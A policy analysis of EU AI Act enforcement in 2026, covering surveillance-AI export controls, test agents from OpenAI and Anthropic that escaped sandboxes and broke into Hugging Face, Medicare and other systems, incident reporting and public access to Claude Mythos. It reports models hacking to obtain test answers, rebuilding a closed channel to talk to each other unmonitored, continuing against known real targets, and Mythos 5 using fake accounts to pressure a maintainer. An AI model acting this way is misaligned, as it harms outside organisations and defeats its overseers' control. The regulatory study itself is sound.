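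Instead, the clause disappeared in negotiations with the member states' governments and the Commission. The final text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, does not contain it. Much of the bargaining was private, so it is hard to tell who gave the clause up, or in return for what. During the talks, Amnesty International published *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, in which its adviser Mher Hakobyan accused lawmakers of a "flagrant double-standard". He argued that they were discussing bans on certain technologies because of the risk to human rights, while seeming ready to let European companies sell the same technologies abroad.

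The accusation has some force because the EU banned these practices as incompatible with fundamental rights, which people outside Europe have too. Enforcing an export ban would also have been fairly simple in one respect, since the exporter is in the EU and an authority can fine it there.

The AI Act is a product-safety law for the European market, while export controls belong to trade policy and rest on a different article of the EU treaties. This is a weak argument against the clause, because lawmakers can base a law on more than one article. The EU also bans the export of equipment for torture and executions under a separate regulation. A stronger objection is that several of the AI Act's bans depend on where and why someone uses the technology. The same emotion-recognition software is legal in a psychology laboratory and illegal in an office. To enforce an export ban, European officials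 would need to know how a customer on another continent uses a program, and they could not go there to check. The customer might also buy from an American or Chinese company instead, although the same argument could be made about torture equipment.

The EU already has a law on sensitive exports, which opponents could also cite, but in 2020 it covered very little surveillance technology.

### Three European companies in China

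Amnesty International's *Out of Control* (September 2020), published while the EU was revising its export law, documented sales of surveillance technology to China by companies from three member states. Morpho, a French company now part of Idemia, won a contract in 2015 to supply facial recognition to the Shanghai police. Axis Communications of Sweden supplied cameras to the police in Guilin for a network that was to grow from 8,000 to 30,000 cameras within a year. Noldus, a Dutch company, sold FaceReader, which analyses facial expressions, to the Ministry of Public Security. In 2018 FaceReader also went to a university in Xinjiang, the region where the authorities were holding huge numbers of Uyghurs in camps.

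The sales are well documented. Amnesty had procurement documents, Idemia and Noldus confirmed the deals, and Axis had advertised some of its police projects on its website. There is less evidence of harm. Noldus said its customers used the software for research, for example on deception by officials suspected of corruption. Amnesty accepted that the software was unsuitable for mass surveillance, and it had not investigated whether the university projects had direct links to state surveillance in Xinjiang. Axis said it had no indication that customers would use the cameras in ways that could violate human rights. Idemia said its system searched recorded footage and could not identify people live. It also told Amnesty that it had refused to sell identification systems to the Chinese authorities since the 2017 merger that created the company.

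European export law did not prevent any of these sales. Dutch customs officers investigated Noldus and concluded in June 2020 that it had not exported anything subject to control. Axis told Amnesty that it did not need a licence for its cameras, and Amnesty called this "exactly the problem" in a press release (Amnesty International, 2020).

### What the Dual-Use Regulation added

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation, revised in May 2021 as *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, governs exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Emailing software to someone outside the EU or making it available to them online counts as an export.

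Exporters need a licence for everything on the control list in Annex I, which has more than 1,800 entries. Most entries come from agreements between supplier countries, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use technology. The regulation's "catch-all" clauses also let an authority require a licence for unlisted items because of what the buyer intends to do with them. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, before 2021 these clauses covered weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military equipment. The 2021 revision added a clause for cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

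The new clause, Article 5, works in three ways:

- A national authority can inform an exporter that an item may be intended for such a use, and the exporter then needs a licence.
- An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
- A member state can pass a law that requires a licence as soon as the exporter has grounds for suspicion. An older count in the National Law Review found that five states had done so.

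All of this applies only to products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. The Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) interpret this narrowly. Covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the design, though not necessarily the only one. The exporter must notify only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse, not if misuse is merely possible, but it must take steps to find out. Facial and emotion recognition do not automatically qualify, but software that analyses stored video might.

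By these standards, the 2021 revision would probably have changed little for the three companies. The guidelines exclude cameras that film people in public places, such as those Axis sold, although they could cover a complete system that combines cameras with AI. Noldus designed FaceReader for laboratory studies whose subjects have agreed to take part. Morpho's system is the most likely to have been covered because it searched stored footage, but the French authorities would have had to conclude that its designers meant it mainly for covert surveillance and to suspect that the Shanghai police might use it for repression. The hypothetical sale of emotion recognition would also fall outside the controls if the police officers knew that the software was monitoring them.

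The EU can be much stricter when its governments agree to sanction a country. The guidelines mention sanctions that restricted exports of certain surveillance equipment to Belarus, Iran, Syria, Myanmar and Venezuela. China, where the three companies Amnesty identified did business, is not among those countries.

### Model weights and AI software

The control list has no entry for model weights or for AI software as such. It describes products by what they do, so an AI program needs a licence if it belongs to a listed category, such as intrusion software or systems for intercepting phone calls. The 2024 update added nuclear equipment, toxins, chemical precursors and noise reduction equipment. The September 2025 update added quantum technology and some advanced chips, but no AI models.

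The Commission can amend the list, but its changes have to conform to what the member states have accepted in the international export-control groups, which can take years to agree. In January 2024 the Commission proposed adding items that these groups had been too slow to decide on. A single member state can also control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights, so a government worried about a particular model would not have to wait for the Commission.

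Even if the EU listed model weights, open-weight models might remain outside the controls, because the list generally exempts software and technology in the public domain. A company would then need a licence to send its weights privately to a single foreign customer, but might not need one to publish them. Online access would raise the question of whether letting a foreigner use a model amounts to exporting it, as Anthropic's models did in the United States.

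### Who checks what leaves

National authorities decide on export licences. The Commission chairs a coordination group, writes guidelines with national governments and publishes an annual report. According to the latest edition, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024, about 3% of all EU goods exports. They refused 487 transactions worth €0.2 billion.

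Exporters made 320 applications for cyber-surveillance items, covering 71 destinations. The authorities granted 293 licences and refused 13, compared with 330 licences and 20 refusals in 2023. The refusal rate of about 4% may mean that officials are lenient, or that companies do not apply when they expect a refusal. Interception systems accounted for 233 applications, communication monitoring software for 46 and intrusion software for 18. That leaves about 23 for everything else, including any facial or emotion recognition that the authorities treated as cyber-surveillance. The new catch-all can hardly have affected many exports of AI, and the Commission's report does not mention AI.

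The equivalent of 415 full-time staff administer these controls across the EU, an average of about 15 per country and far more in total than the AI Office has. In 2024 the authorities carried out 1,353 compliance audits, recorded 270 infringements and imposed 144 penalties. However, they look only for listed goods and a few dangerous uses.

Nobody in the EU monitors AI exports as such. The AI Office has no mandate to do so, though it might learn of a foreign customer while investigating a model for other reasons. National market surveillance authorities check products on sale in Europe. Licensing authorities normally hear of a sale if the product is on the export control list, if the exporter reports it, or if someone else, such as an intelligence service, warns them. A European company can probably sell emotion recognition openly to a foreign police force without any public body knowing.

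A change would most likely come through the Dual-Use Regulation. The Commission has begun an overall evaluation of it, according to its *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). A public consultation opened in July and was due to close on 15 October 2026, as MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported. The Commission said the regulation might need changes to deal with new security threats, but it also wants to reduce the administrative burden on exporters, which a licence requirement for AI would increase.

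## AI agents that escaped from testing: the first EU inquiry

Most duties in the AI Act begin when a model reaches the EU market, so the Act may not apply to a model that its developer has never sold. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The European Commission has questioned both companies, but by 6 December it had not opened formal proceedings. Lawyers still disagreed about whether the Act covers such tests.

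### What the agents did

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

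OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack (OpenAI, 2026). It had made them less likely to refuse and left off the filters that normally block such activity, to measure the most they could do. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet, but the models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test solutions, and broke into its systems to get them. They also used exposed login details to enter four accounts at other online services. OpenAI found no sign that the models were pursuing any goal other than a good result in the test.

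Two of the models matter for the legal dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a commercial product. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident.

Later accounts reflected worse on OpenAI. Küsters' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August. Copies of the model had been sharing useful discoveries with each other. OpenAI closed the channel they were using, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The company's monitoring missed the activity, which came to light about two months later because heavy traffic from the models had caused an outage. A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before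 the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This could matter if the Commission ever wants to fine OpenAI, because the Commission would have to show intent or negligence.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments, had left them with internet access. Claude mistook real companies for part of the exercise. In the worst case, it got into a database with several hundred rows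 of real data.

The three models involved responded differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped once it found evidence that the target was real.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. The company stressed that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well the model follows its developers' intentions. That distinction is useful to engineers but may not help Anthropic much with a regulator, because leaving a connection open by mistake is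 a fairly ordinary example of negligence.

### From talks to formal questions

Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, officials said they were in contact with the companies and expected more information. They would then decide whether to "follow up more formally", Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). This was the usual order, since the Office prefers to start with informal dialogue.

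Accounts of the first formal information requests differ on the date, the number of recipients and the subject, but they probably describe the same round of requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August. A Commission spokesman had confirmed them by 26 August, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Other reports mention requests to a few leading developers at the end of August.

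The companies did not all receive the same questions, which would explain most of the confusion about what the requests covered. Together, the requests covered safety, security, copyright and how companies train their models. Copyright and training material concern every provider of a general-purpose model. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, which sets stricter duties for those models. These are probably the security questions that Mondaq (2026) describes, which asked how a company tests its models for cybersecurity risks, what stops a model from doing things nobody approved, and what the company does when a model escapes.

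It is less certain whether OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer in August. Mondaq lists both, along with Google DeepMind, as reported recipients of the security questions, but the Commission did not name any recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. That description would fit OpenAI and Anthropic rather well, given the talks in July.

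On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the break-ins. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. A company can be fined for giving a false or incomplete answer to a formal request.

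The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk noted in November. The question about effects in the EU matters for jurisdiction. Hugging Face is an American company with a large office in Paris, and Anthropic did not name the three organisations that Claude had entered.

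The European Commission said its Scientific Panel of independent experts also held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over models, how well people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself. Virkkunen told the panel that the requests covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that nothing had changed two days later. Opening an investigation would mean that the Commission was ready to argue in public that the AI Act applies, which it has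 so far only suggested, but not that it had found a breach.

### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and exempt work must still follow other EU law (text in the database of ETO, a Georgetown University research project). One of the Act's recitals confirms that the exemption also covers commercial product development until the product reaches the market (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). Lawmakers wanted developers to experiment without first meeting the requirements for a finished product.

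OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models, some of them unreleased. Küsters, of the German think tank cep, therefore concludes that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. There are three main arguments against this conclusion.

**An accidental escape does not fit the Act's definition of real-world testing well.** Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts to act in the real world. The exception for real-world testing seems to support this, but Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An example would be a hospital trying out diagnostic software on consenting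 patients. OpenAI did not intend to test anything on Hugging Face.

Uuk could make a better argument from the word "testing". The exemption covers testing, and breaking into another company's database is arguably not testing, even if it began during a test. A court that considers the purpose of the law might accept this. A company would reply that the Act's duties apply to models on the market, and that an unreleased model does not enter the market by escaping. Even if the exemption covers the break-in, data-protection law and national laws against hacking still apply, but the AI Office does not enforce them.

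**The companies were already using the models internally.** The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately. Nobody had bought the prototype, but under Recital 97 of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

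*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, develops this argument in detail. Under the Act, a company puts a system into service when it supplies it for first use to a customer or "for own use in the Union". Companies usually connect a model to tools and give it permissions, which makes it part of a system. So once staff start using that system for their work, the model inside it counts as being on the market. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover weak AI systems that a company uses internally but not the most capable general-purpose models, which can do far more damage.

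The argument is a good one for internal use in general, and it matters because companies can use models internally for months before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. It works less well for the tests of summer 2026, for three reasons:

- If testing a model internally were enough to place it on the market, Article 2(8) would have almost nothing left to exempt. Pistillo accepts that research and testing before internal deployment arguably fall outside the Act. The Commission would therefore have to show that staff were using the prototype for something besides tests, for example to write code.
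- The company's own use must be "in the Union". OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and may have run the tests entirely outside Europe. The Act's rule on output used in the EU would hardly help, since it would be a stretch to describe a break-in as use of output by its victim.
- Recital 97 cannot override the Act's articles, and Article 3(63) expressly leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before market placement out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

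**Some of the models were already on the market.** This is the simplest argument, and probably the Commission's best. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released in Europe, and that OpenAI therefore had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Article 2(8) protects only what happens before a model is placed on the market, so it doesn't obviously protect tests of a model that is already on sale.

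OpenAI could point to its statement that the prototype was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. It could also argue that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test was never on the market, because the company had altered it to refuse less often. Regulators would take a risk by accepting this second argument, because a developer could then avoid the Act by making a small change to a product before every dangerous test. The argument also does not fit easily with Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The code of practice that both companies signed applies these duties throughout a model's life, including before release.

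The same reasoning could apply to Anthropic, at least for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Whether the exemption covers a test would then depend on whether the test took place before or after the model's release. A prototype that never leaves the company would still be the hardest case, even if it were the most dangerous.

The people who told Bloomberg about the planned investigations suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the Commission could examine whether a company that sells advanced models in Europe had properly considered what those models might do during a test. It would not have to treat the break-in itself as illegal under the AI Act.

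Timing is also a problem, because the known incidents all happened before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026. The providers' duties had applied for a year by then, but a company would surely object to a fine for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued after that date, such as a missing report or security measures that still had not improved.

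### Does the law need to change?

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to state as soon as possible how it interprets the exemption. He considers case-by-case assessment "not enough for legal certainty". He told MLex that if the exemption covers models that escape from tests, the Act needs an update. He argues that the risk begins when the technology exists, not when a company offers it to the public.

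The first part of this is hard to dispute, because the text doesn't settle whether a company must report an escaped prototype. The second part describes a different law from the one Lagodinsky helped to write. The Act makes market placement the trigger for most duties. A Commission guideline could clarify that trigger, but Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the Act to replace it with technical capability.

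Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, doubts that the Act is sufficient for frontier models, whichever way the Commission reads the exemption. He told MLex that the Office cannot restrict a model on the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. The first claim is wrong, because Article 93 allows such restrictions. But it is nearly right for the prototype, which OpenAI never offered to anybody. There is nothing to withdraw, and the Office has no clear power to order a company in California to stop an experiment. It could require changes to the models on sale in Europe and hope that OpenAI applied the same precautions to its other models.

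OpenAI's and Anthropic's public accounts of the incidents mainly cover what happened and what the companies will change. Both companies have reasons to cooperate with the Commission even if they think the Act doesn't apply, since they sell a great deal in Europe and will need to deal with the same officials about their next models. But voluntary cooperation would not settle whether the Act applies.

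### Which incidents a company must report

Article 55, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

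- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights,
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition suits a faulty medical device better than an agent that gets into someone else's computer. The theft of a database might qualify if it contained personal information, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but a break-in that damaged nothing and exposed nobody's data might not. The code of practice is more specific, giving signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

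This leaves room for incidents to go without a formal report, as OpenAI's record shows. The company formally reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Outside researchers made two other OpenAI incidents public, and the Office received no formal report of one of them.

| Incident | When it happened | How the public learned of it | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Summer 2026 | Hugging Face announced the attack, then OpenAI admitted responsibility | Yes |
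| German wiki | Spring 2026 | Outside researchers | Yes, though one report disagrees |
| RubyGems | May 2026 | Outside researchers | No, as of 18 September |
| Three organisations entered by Claude | From April 2026 | Anthropic's own review | Anthropic briefed the Commission before publication |

OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki, an abandoned website, for two months. They wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to each other. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leadership had known about it for weeks. Two days later The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not filed one. Regnier's on-the-record confirmation is probably the better evidence. He would not say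 when the report had arrived, so his confirmation does not show whether OpenAI delayed.

Regnier warned companies that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must describe precisely what the company plans to do about the problem.

RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download software. On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv concluded that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

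OpenAI may be right about the law. If its agents did nothing harmful, the Act's definition would not cover what they did. But the company deciding whether an incident was serious has a reason to find that it was not, and the Office can check that decision only if it hears about the incident from someone else. Five days after the researchers' disclosure, OpenAI published more cases of models behaving unexpectedly and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

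The larger weakness is that companies often do not know what their agents have done. OpenAI's monitoring missed the activity that led to the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic found its incidents only because it looked for them, about three months after the first ones occurred. A deadline of five days from discovery does little when an incident goes unnoticed for months. Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify how companies should report incidents from tests before release, through the code of practice, guidance or a new mechanism. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. The AI Office could ask for records from tests under its existing powers, at least for models that the Act covers, but its staff would have to read them, and only about 40 of them work on the safety of advanced models.

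### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

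Australia has no equivalent of the AI Act. The national AI plan its government published in December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws, and its new AI Safety Institute was to advise regulators rather than act as one. After the Medicare breach, authorities therefore had to look for powers in laws on crime, privacy and cybersecurity.

The Australian Federal Police can investigate unauthorised access to computer data under the Criminal Code, which can apply to people abroad when the result occurs in Australia. The main offences require someone to cause access they know is unauthorised. A prosecutor would struggle to prove this if an agent did something that nobody at OpenAI had asked for or expected.

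Privacy law depends less on intent. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces the Privacy Act, which covers foreign companies that do business in Australia. A court can impose a penalty of up to A$50 million on a company for a serious interference with privacy, or more if the company's turnover or its gain from the breach was large enough. But the act protects personal information, so the commissioner would have little basis to act if the agent saw only statistics. The organisation that holds the data has the duty to notify people of a breach. Here that was the government, which could not do so because it had not noticed the breach.

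Australia has something close to the independent accident investigation that Küsters wants in Europe. A 2024 law created a Cyber Incident Review Board, which examines serious incidents without assigning blame and can demand documents from companies. It can review attacks that were new or complex enough for others to learn from, and a break-in by an AI agent seems to qualify. But the board can only recommend changes, and it reviews an incident after the immediate response is over.

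None of these laws seems to have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government in June that its agent had broken in. In the EU, the company would at least have had to consider whether the breach was a serious incident. The AI Act's definition of that term does not expressly exclude harm outside Europe, so OpenAI might even have had to report the Medicare breach to the EU.

By November the Australian government was planning stricter rules for AI. Requiring developers to report break-ins by their own agents would most directly address the three months of silence, and Australia could enforce this fairly easily against OpenAI, which has customers there. The requirement would work only for break-ins the developer had discovered.

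## Access to Claude Mythos: who could examine a restricted model

A public body that can test a model does not have to rely on what the company reports about it. Few bodies could test Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking for a general release, so it gave access only to organisations it chose, under a programme called Project Glasswing. They were supposed to use the model to secure important software before similar models became widely available. About 50 companies had access at first, according to The Decoder. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that the programme later grew to roughly 200 organisations, including NATO.

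Four public bodies had reasons to examine Mythos Preview and its successors, Mythos 5 (June) and Mythos 5.1 (September), but their access varied widely.

| Body | Can it compel access? | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Published test results in April | Was testing it by July | Not before release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No | US agencies were among the early users | US government tested the related Fable 5 before launch | Comparable US organisations reportedly had access |
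| EU AI Office | Since 2 August 2026 | None by May | None announced | None announced |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | No | None | From September | None as of September |

### The British and American institutes

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. It is a research organisation inside a government department and has no statutory powers over companies. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the institute had about 250 staff in August 2025 and that Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

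The institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and has made the tests harder as the models improved. It also tests the safeguards meant to stop misuse. Fable 5 is a public version of Mythos 5 with more restrictions. Before Anthropic launched it, the institute, the US government and several private firms spent weeks trying to get around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that would unlock most of the forbidden abilities at once.

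CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

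By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can measure what a model can do, including things it would normally refuse. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. NIST's announcement gave no figures for CAISI's staff or budget. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the British institute had more overall capacity, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

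Neither institute can demand a model, block its release or fine its developer. If the testers find something dangerous, they can tell the company and their own government, or publish the result. The Commerce Department did force Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, but it used an export-control letter and did not need CAISI's agreements.

### What the British testers found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called "capture-the-flag", a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and exploit it to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

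These tasks measure one skill at a time, but a real attack may link dozens of steps across many computers. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

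Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The simulation was also easier than most real targets, because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

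The model failed at Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be chance, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

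A company that warns the public about its product's extraordinary abilities is also advertising it, so independent measurements were useful. The British government had them within weeks of the announcement.

### Europe's requests

The EU had to ask for voluntary access because the AI Office could not use its powers until August. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools and asked for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

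Parliament's internal market committee also invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May with officials from the Commission and ENISA. Anthropic declined, saying the invitation had come at short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told the committee that her staff had spoken with Anthropic but had not obtained the model. She called the model's capabilities significant, presumably based on what Anthropic and the British testers had published.

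Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the hearing that companies were already finding and repairing flaws with less advanced models. He did not think the delay was urgent, and expected a few painful years but no "doomsday". His point has some force for ENISA's defensive work, since most organisations have plenty of known flaws to repair, but it does not help the AI Office judge whether Mythos itself is safe enough.

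On 11 May Politico reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model of its own that could find and exploit security flaws. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote that the company was also contacting member states and wanted to help Europe defend its institutions and infrastructure. The Commission could not learn much about Mythos by testing OpenAI's model, but the offer made Anthropic's reluctance more conspicuous. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported that ENISA later received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and then GPT-6 Astra. ENISA had Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

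Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). A few days later, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on secure conditions, Pisonero Hernández wrote in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. One disputed point was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European officials used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

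There was good reason to take the conditions seriously. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute discovered that models had acted against real people during its hacking tests. In the worst case, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. Nobody suffered harm. But if one of the world's most experienced testing bodies could lose control of the model, a less experienced one might well too.

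The American export order in June then interrupted access. Techzine reports that even after the Commerce Department withdrew the order, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA may use the model only for defence, and neither the Commission nor Anthropic would say which configuration the agency had received. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

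*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS during the June shutdown, described the EU as "queuing" for access that Washington could cut off overnight. It called for an AI Office able to evaluate hacking capabilities itself. With ENISA and its own research service, the Commission is building a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026.

### What changed in August

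According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen told Parliament in June that requests for access would become mandatory in August where necessary. The Commission gained the power to demand access on 2 August, under Article 92 of the AI Act. But ENISA's access in September seems to have come from the voluntary deal. ENISA cannot use Article 92 itself, and the Commission has not announced any formal demand for Mythos. The Commission's spokesperson said the access followed "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic.

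It is hard to tell whether the new power influenced Anthropic. A company that expects a binding demand has less to gain from refusing a voluntary request. But Anthropic made its offer two months before the power took effect, and the American order explains some of the delay. The Commission has not said what led to the agreement.

Article 92 applies to models on the EU market, so Anthropic could also have contested a formal demand by arguing that Mythos was not on that market, because it had shared the model only with selected American organisations. In May, Sioli herself spoke of what she hoped would happen if Anthropic released Mythos to the general public.

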